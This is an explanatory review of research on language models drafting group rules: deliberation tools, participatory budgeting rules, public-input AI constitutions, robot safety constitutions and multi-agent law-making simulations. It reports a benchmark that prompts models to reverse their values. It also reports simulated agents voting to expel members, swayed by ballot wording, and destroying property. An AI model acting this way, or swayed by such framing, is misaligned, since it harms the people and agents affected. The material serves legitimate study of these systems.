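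The trials measured agreement within groups, not variety between them. If a hundred towns each reached a consensus on a charter, those charters could all be different or all be the same. Researchers could test this by giving the system opinions from many towns and comparing the final statements with one another, using statements by human mediators as the baseline.

### Minority positions

A group statement can also lose variety by leaving out what only a few people want. The designers of the Habermas Machine checked for this in their trials. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after the critiques tended to give minorities more than their share.

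That result concerns the overall balance of a statement, and a balanced statement can still omit a specific proposal. Suppose six residents want an elected mayor and two want a town meeting. A statement calling for "accountable leadership and a strong voice for citizens" might seem to reflect both views without showing that two residents wanted a town meeting. A stricter test would list each minority's specific proposals and check whether a reader could identify them from the statement.

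Large public consultations make this harder to check. Stokel-Walker describes Consult, a UK government tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in around two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread everything. If they read a random sample of 500 responses and 50 people held some unusual view, the sample would have only a 39 percent chance of including any of them. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, stresses that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate.

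The responses may also be less varied to begin with. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an AI tool for objecting to UK planning applications already exists. If thousands of people use the same tool to write their objections, an accurate summary will reflect the tool's arguments as well as the public's.

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On his reading, Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's training data, optimization goal and method of combining opinions all contain a view of what deliberation is for. The two voting formulas for Alder Creek are a simple example.

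Other systems preserve more of the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote and maps where they disagree. It also describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. If a quarter of Alder Creek wanted a town meeting, one statement in a set of four could propose it. The town would still have to adopt a single charter, but its residents would see the alternative before they voted.

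### Searching for rules instead of drafting them

A model asked to draft a rule proposes whatever design its training and the request make likely. Another approach is to have the model propose many rules and keep the ones that perform best. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) applies this approach to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects a city should fund. The rules are computer programs that turn ballots into a list of projects within the budget.

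LLMRule keeps a collection of rules and scores each one on real budgeting votes. It then asks a language model for new rules, giving it existing rules as examples and choosing higher-scoring ones more often. It scores the new rules and repeats the process. An unusual rule can survive this search if it works well, even if a model would rarely propose it when asked for a single answer.

The score rewards residents' total satisfaction, for example the number of funded projects that each resident approved, added up over all residents. It also includes a penalty for unfairness. The fairness standard looks for groups of residents who all approve the same set of projects and whose share of the budget could pay for it. If the group has *g* of the *n* voters, the budget is *b* and the projects cost *c*, the condition is

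(*g*/*n*) × *b* ≥ *c*.

Every member of such a group should be at least as satisfied as if the city had funded that set of projects.

Suppose 1,000 residents have $100,000 to spend. All 700 residents on the east side approve the same ten projects, which cost $10,000 each. The 300 on the west side approve only a $20,000 playground and a $10,000 bus shelter. Their share of the budget is $30,000, which is just enough for both. Funding all ten eastern projects gives total satisfaction of 7,000 but leaves the west side with nothing. Funding seven of them along with the playground and the shelter meets the fairness standard, but total satisfaction falls to 5,500.

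Rules can't always meet the standard in full, so Thach and colleagues score how close each one comes. Checking every possible group would take far too long, but they prove that for each set of projects they need to check only the largest group that approves all of it, because if everyone in that group is satisfied, so is everyone in any smaller group within it. With ten projects there are only 1,024 sets to check, however many people vote.

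The researchers tested the system on more than 600 real votes in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. Its rules generally produced more total satisfaction than existing human-designed rules, at a similar level of fairness. One of the best-known fair rules, the Method of Equal Shares, typically leaves part of the budget unspent, so other rules can produce more satisfaction by spending it.

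Cities that search for a rule could still all end up with the same one if they used the same score and the same past votes. They would at least have evidence that the rule performed well, and a city that cared more about fairness could increase the penalty and might get a different rule. The study didn't measure how much the rules varied, only how well they performed, so it doesn't show whether searching produces more variety than asking a model for a rule directly.

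Most of a charter is harder to score than a budgeting rule. Researchers can apply a new budgeting rule to old ballots, though residents might have voted differently if they had known the rule, but they can't rerun a town's last 20 years with an elected mayor. Some charter provisions can still be tested on existing records. Alder Creek could use its attendance records to estimate how many past meetings would have been valid with a quorum of three, four or five, and how many would have been valid if the main votes had all been in winter.

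## Models writing rules for AI systems

Rules for AI systems are easier to test than town charters because researchers can train two models that differ only in the principles they learned from, or run the same simulated community dozens of times under different laws. Researchers have used language models to help write both AI constitutions, which shape how one model behaves, and laws for groups of agents (models that act in a shared environment over many turns).

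### From public input to an AI constitution

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used to train Claude, a model critiques and revises its own answers using written principles. Further training then rewards answers that a model judges to fit those principles. A small group of employees usually chooses the principles.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to supply the rules instead. (This is the experiment Pourdavood cites for its effect on bias.) Participants added 1,127 statements on Pol.is and voted on one another's. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

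To choose among these, the researchers divided participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 90 percent in the other scores 0.855, while one with 95 and 60 percent scores 0.57. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each. The researchers set this cutoff by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's list of principles and keeping the most widely accepted public statements until they also had 95.

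This filter protects each group from being outvoted, but it also removes statements people disagree on. So if several countries ran the same procedure, their documents could look more alike than their citizens' views do.

People merged and reworded the statements by hand, for example combining one about "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one about helping "in an honest manner". About half of the concepts in the finished document also appeared in Anthropic's list, but the finished document put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Seven of the 21 example statements that started the process came from Anthropic's principles, which may have added to the overlap, though Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference.

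The team then trained one model on each document and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but neither model leaned more than the other toward any American political group. Two documents that shared only half their concepts thus produced models that were alike on most tests.

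Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, gave the merging and rewording to language models so that the process could handle input from far more people. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from two kinds of human writing: the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and survey responses about how AI should behave in general. It has four steps:

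1. A version of GPT-4.1 rephrases each response as one or more general principles.
2. An algorithm groups principles whose embeddings are close together.
3. GPT-4.1 summarizes the five principles closest to the center of each group.
4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best. Principles from people's reasons score well if they predict people's preferences. Those from the survey score well if they are central among the embeddings, which serves as a rough stand-in for consensus.

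Each step can lose a distinct view. In one of the paper's examples of rephrasing, a survey respondent wants an AI that is friendly, avoids vile content, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The model turns this into three principles but omits respect.

Grouping has the same weakness as comparing charters by embedding distance. Suppose one person writes that AI should remember what users tell it, and another writes that it should do so only with their consent. The two principles would probably be grouped together, and a summary such as "AI should remember user preferences responsibly" would hide the disagreement. If the principle requiring consent was not among the five most central in the group, the model writing the summary would not receive it.

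Bell and colleagues set a minimum similarity for grouping principles, so an unusual principle can remain on its own. Earlier methods fixed the number of groups in advance, which can force unrelated principles together. For the survey responses, Bell and colleagues first use a clustering method designed to represent each set of values in proportion to its size. They allow roughly one group for every three statements, so a view that only one or two people express is not guaranteed to be represented.

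Survey participants preferred the resulting document to one that a model had inferred from people's choices alone, and rated it more pluralistic. But they were judging the finished text, which doesn't show which views went into each principle.

### Different principles from the same choices

Inverse Constitutional AI infers principles from people's choices alone. A model is shown pairs of answers and which one a person preferred in each, and it proposes principles that would explain the preferences. Usually, several principles could explain the same preference. For example, Bell and colleagues describe a user who reports having "a flurk in my glooben" and two polite answers that ask what this means. The preferred answer was longer and more specific, which could explain the choice, but the person said they chose it because the other one sounded snarky.

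If every model filled such gaps the same way, AI constitutions from different developers would converge even when the developers consulted different people. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found a case in which two models filled them differently. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each derived principles from the same collection of human choices, then used them to predict choices they had not seen. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 65.7 percent for DeepSeek and 66.0 percent for GPT-4o mini, where guessing would give 50 percent. But DeepSeek's leading principles favored answers that showed understanding of the user's concern or paid attention to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's favored answers that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice about cash flow.

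This example shows that different models can write clearly different principles from the same evidence, but not how often they do. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the accuracies matched, and the example has only one run per model. Many of the principles are also very narrow (one favors "more detailed cleaning steps"), so a second run of the same model might have produced a different list.

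The two documents could also lead to different decisions despite their equal accuracy. They would agree on 55 percent of the choices if their errors were unrelated, as few as 32 percent if they never erred on the same choice, and close to 100 percent if their errors nearly all coincided.

Models given the same document may still make different decisions. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favored 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for one model asked twice. Decisions also depended on how the principles were combined. A model that read the whole document agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles 73.4 percent of the time. Similarity of text and similarity of behavior therefore need to be measured separately for AI constitutions.

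### What the robot constitutions measured

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built some of their 339 robot constitutions from pictures. A model took an ordinary photograph from a home or office, proposed a dangerous change such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and wrote rules to prevent the resulting harm. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Another procedure assembled the rules into a constitution, adding only those that were new and did not conflict with the others.

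The researchers then had a model look for situations in which a rule would fail and amend the rule to cover them, up to ten times. They ran their safety benchmark twice for each constitution and counted the verdicts that matched people's. In the second run, they prompted the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
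| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Best model-written version, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The model-written constitution leads Asimov's laws by only 2.6 points under the normal prompt but by 15.8 under the reversed one. Its advantage is mainly that its text, at about 298,000 characters, is detailed enough for a model with bad values to follow. Amendment did not always improve scores, and ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

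Apart from the scores, the paper contains two hints of convergence. Specific rules became general after repeated amendment, and rules within an amended constitution came to resemble each other. If constitutions that started out different all drifted toward the same generalities, they would also become more like one another. Researchers could check this by measuring how much the constitutions differ from one another before and after amendment.

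### When models write for later models

Language models are now used at several stages of training other models. Bell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write principles and then trained a model on them. In Constitutional AI, a model judges which answers fit a set of principles. One model's tendencies can therefore reach another through the principles it writes and through its judgments of answers.

These are single passes. They might become a loop, though this is conjecture, in which a model trained on one document helps write the next and the range of principles shrinks each time. Suppose a document contains 100 distinct principles, and each revision merges one in ten into another. If nobody adds anything, 59 remain after five revisions. If people add ten new principles each time, the number stays at 100. Whether a loop narrows the documents would depend heavily on how much new human input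 each revision includes.

A loop could also drop principles because they had worked. Bell and colleagues point out that people comparing a model's answers rarely mention problems the model already avoids. If a model never insults its users, people will seldom cite insults as a reason for preferring one answer to another, and a document based on their reasons may omit the subject. The next model might then receive no training on it. Bell and colleagues added the survey of general values partly to capture such concerns.

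Two studies also give reason to doubt that the effect would be large. Bell and colleagues found little difference on benchmarks between models trained on two different documents, although one model's answers emphasized ethics and safety more. Huang and colleagues likewise found similar performance on most tests. If changing the whole document has a modest effect, small wording changes should usually have a smaller one, at least over a single generation.

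No published experiment has tracked what happens over several generations when each model writes the principles used to train the next. Researchers could run a small version with open models. They could have a model write principles from a fixed set of public comments, train the next model on those principles, and repeat this four times. A second series would receive new comments at each step. Researchers could count the distinct principles in each document to see whether the range narrowed. They could also ask each model to draft the same town charter to see whether any narrowing carried over to other rules the models write.

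### Who should write the document

Huang and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how models behave. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, and that a fair procedure can make a result acceptable even to people who disagree with it. Bell and colleagues also focus on procedure. They see their method as a source of candidate principles that people could then debate or vote on.

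Sermanet and colleagues care more about who can change the rules afterward. They oppose a single universal constitution for robots because laws and cultures differ, and they want people in each setting to review and edit the rules. A factory might require robots to stop whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work beside people. But they also value a shared document as a "common denominator" that holds different models to the same standards.

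Wider participation would make these documents more legitimate, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more varied. If ten developers each surveyed a representative sample of Americans and kept only the statements that nearly everyone accepted, they would probably end up with ten similar documents. Ten small teams of employees might write more varied documents, but they would have much less claim to speak for anyone else. A developer that wanted both legitimacy and variety could consult different communities and let each keep some principles that the others reject. Pourdavood's finding that Claude's answers were closest to the values of a few wealthy countries suggests that this approach would matter most to people outside those countries.

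### Laws that agents propose and vote on

In the second task, models have a direct stake in the rules they write, at least within a simulation. In the NomicLaw experiment, mixed and single-model groups differed in their voting as well as in their legal themes. Hota and Jokinen report that Llama 2 voted for its own proposals 87 percent of the time when grouped with copies of itself, while no model in the mixed groups voted for its own more than 44 percent of the time.

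Group size explains some of these contrasts. The proposal that opened the first round won in 25 percent of single-model games and 12 percent of mixed ones, a difference Hota and Jokinen attribute to model diversity. But the single-model games had five participants and the mixed games had ten, so the rates expected by chance are 20 and 10 percent.

In the mixed groups, five of the ten models won 74 of the 90 rounds with a clear winner, including 21 won by DeepSeek-R1. A group can therefore include ten models and still take most of its rules from half of them. The experiment ended with the vote, so no model had to follow the rules it had passed.

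Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put the rules that agents wrote into effect. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity. An agent starves if it can't obtain seven units of fish in a round from its catch or its savings. Agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tests each law, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority apply automatically in every later round.

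Rehm ran eight models separately, five times in each setting, and counted a community as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When fish were plentiful, 75.0 percent of communities with law-making succeeded, compared with 52.5 percent of those without it. That difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.211). When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, almost no communities succeeded, either with law-making (2.5 percent) or without it (0 percent).

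The agents made 2,171 proposals and enacted 531. The vote narrowed the range of laws considerably:

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Approximate share of enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 47% | 67% |
| Welfare payments | 30% | 28% |
| Removal of members | 21% | 2% |

The last column comes from multiplying each kind's share of the proposals by the rate at which it passed. Two proposals picked at random would be of the same kind about 35 percent of the time, and two enacted laws about 54 percent. So models can look fairly inventive when they draft proposals but much more uniform once a majority has to agree. People might well vote the same way, since few would choose to exile a neighbor, but the study has no human groups for comparison.

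The form of the ballot strongly affected how agents voted. In a controlled test, 8.3 percent of votes favored a law removing a member when the ballot named the victim, compared with 54.7 percent when the removal lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. Showing agents the full program did not close this gap. On other ballots about the scarce lake, 91 percent of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after one about self-interest. Communities using the same ballot design might therefore pass the same kinds of laws for reasons largely unrelated to the models' values.

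Very different institutions can also produce similar success rates, so comparing only the rates can miss the difference. Under severe scarcity, extended reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each raised the success rate to 27.5 percent. All eleven successful communities in the reasoning condition had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful communities with a treasury kept all five agents alive by sharing out its contents.

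### Rules that have to work

A model that drafts rules in one attempt gets no feedback on how they perform. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a search like the one that produced the budgeting rules, and scored each new constitution on two trial games played under it. In each game, two teams with six agents in total gathered materials for building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

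The score, *S*, combines productivity (*P*), the share of agents that survive (*V*) and the amount of conflict (*C*), each from 0 to 1:

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*, with a minimum of 0.

Because four of the six agents always leave the game, the highest possible score is 0.6.

| Constitution | Score | Share of actions spent communicating |
|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 62.2% |
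| One draft by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Best result of the search | 0.556 | 0.9% |

Claude's draft told agents to survive, cooperate, avoid harm, compete and adapt. The search produced more specific instructions. The first is to deposit needed materials at once, and another allows a public message only when an agent has found at least two resources. Agents that followed these rules could predict one another's behavior and had little need to talk. Nothing in the human-written principles or Claude's draft had indicated that less communication would help.

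But the comparison exaggerates what feedback adds. It sets one draft by Claude against the best of many versions the search tried. Claude's instructions, as printed in the paper, describe the game but not the scoring formula, and they allow at most six rules, while the winning constitution has seven. A fairer test would give Claude the formula, generate as many drafts as the search did, and keep the one that did best in trial games.

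Searches can also get stuck at low scores. Three searches that used a single population of constitutions reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, so one never matched Claude's single draft. Two searches that each used three populations, which developed separately and occasionally exchanged their best members, reached 0.530 and 0.577. Variety among drafts was useful here because it gave the search more than one starting point.

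Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared this kind of search with deliberation in 180 simulation runs, all using GPT-OSS-120B. In one set of groups, agents began with no rules and could propose and vote on amendments every ten turns. A second set received a finished constitution from a search, and a third had no constitution.

One of the three settings was a public goods game. Each round, six agents receive ten tokens apiece and decide how many to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. If all six contribute everything, each receives 15 tokens. But an agent gets back only a quarter of each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens. Groups with the evolved constitution scored 0.472 in this game, compared with 0.376 for deliberating groups. On the grid, the evolved constitution led by 0.139. In a trading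 game, neither method made a significant difference.

Then the researchers changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that full contributions of ten tokens returned only 7.5. The evolved constitution still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't, and became the worst of the three options. Deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and wrote rules to suit it, scoring 0.536 compared with 0.477 for the evolved constitution. A search finds rules that fit the conditions it was run in, so a town that adopted such a rule would have to watch for changes in those conditions.

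Both methods used feedback, since the deliberating agents also saw how their rules were working, but the search also compared many complete constitutions over whole games. It repeatedly found that rules should have members pay a token to punish anyone who held back, which none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members.

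That explanation may be too broad. Only ten of those 30 groups played the public goods game, where paying to punish was one of the listed actions. The paper's sample of deliberated rules also includes a 5 percent penalty for low contributions, and Rehm's agents proposed expelling members quite often. Penalties and membership were among the few things a law could change in Rehm's simulation, so the available options may have shaped the agents' proposals as much as any reluctance did.

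### The same rules in different hands

Deliberation produced more variable scores than evolution did, with a standard deviation of 0.091 compared with 0.017 on the grid. The difference is weak evidence about how varied the rules produced by searches are, because every evolved group in a setting received the same constitution, while each deliberating group wrote its own.

The Emergence simulations show how much results can differ when the starting text is the same. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a virtual town whose agents receive a five-article constitution, which they can amend by proposing changes at the town hall. Under the first article, the constitution is not final. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the town run by Grok lost all ten agents within four days, while the one run by Gemini kept all ten, despite conflict and destruction of property toward the end. Nothing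 enforced the rules in that first season. Agents could report a crime, but the report had no effect.

Each model has only one reported town, so chance may explain part of the contrast. The contrast is still a reason not to judge rules by their text alone. A promise of due process that names no judge, like many in Ricaud and Galushko's 40 drafts, might work tolerably well among cooperative agents and fail completely among others.

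No study has tested whether mixing models produces more varied working rules. The mixed groups in NomicLaw never had to act under the laws they wrote, and the experiments by Rehm, Kumar and colleagues, and Niranjani and colleagues used a single model in each community. One experiment could test both mixing and feedback. Groups of six copies of one model and groups of six different models would write rules for the same fishery, either in one attempt or with a chance to revise after each of ten trial games. With 20 groups of each kind, researchers could code every final set of rules for features such as catch limits, penalties and voting thresholds, and calculate how much the rules vary among groups of the same kind. If the groups that revised all settled on the same catch limit and fine, feedback would have improved their rules without making them more varied.
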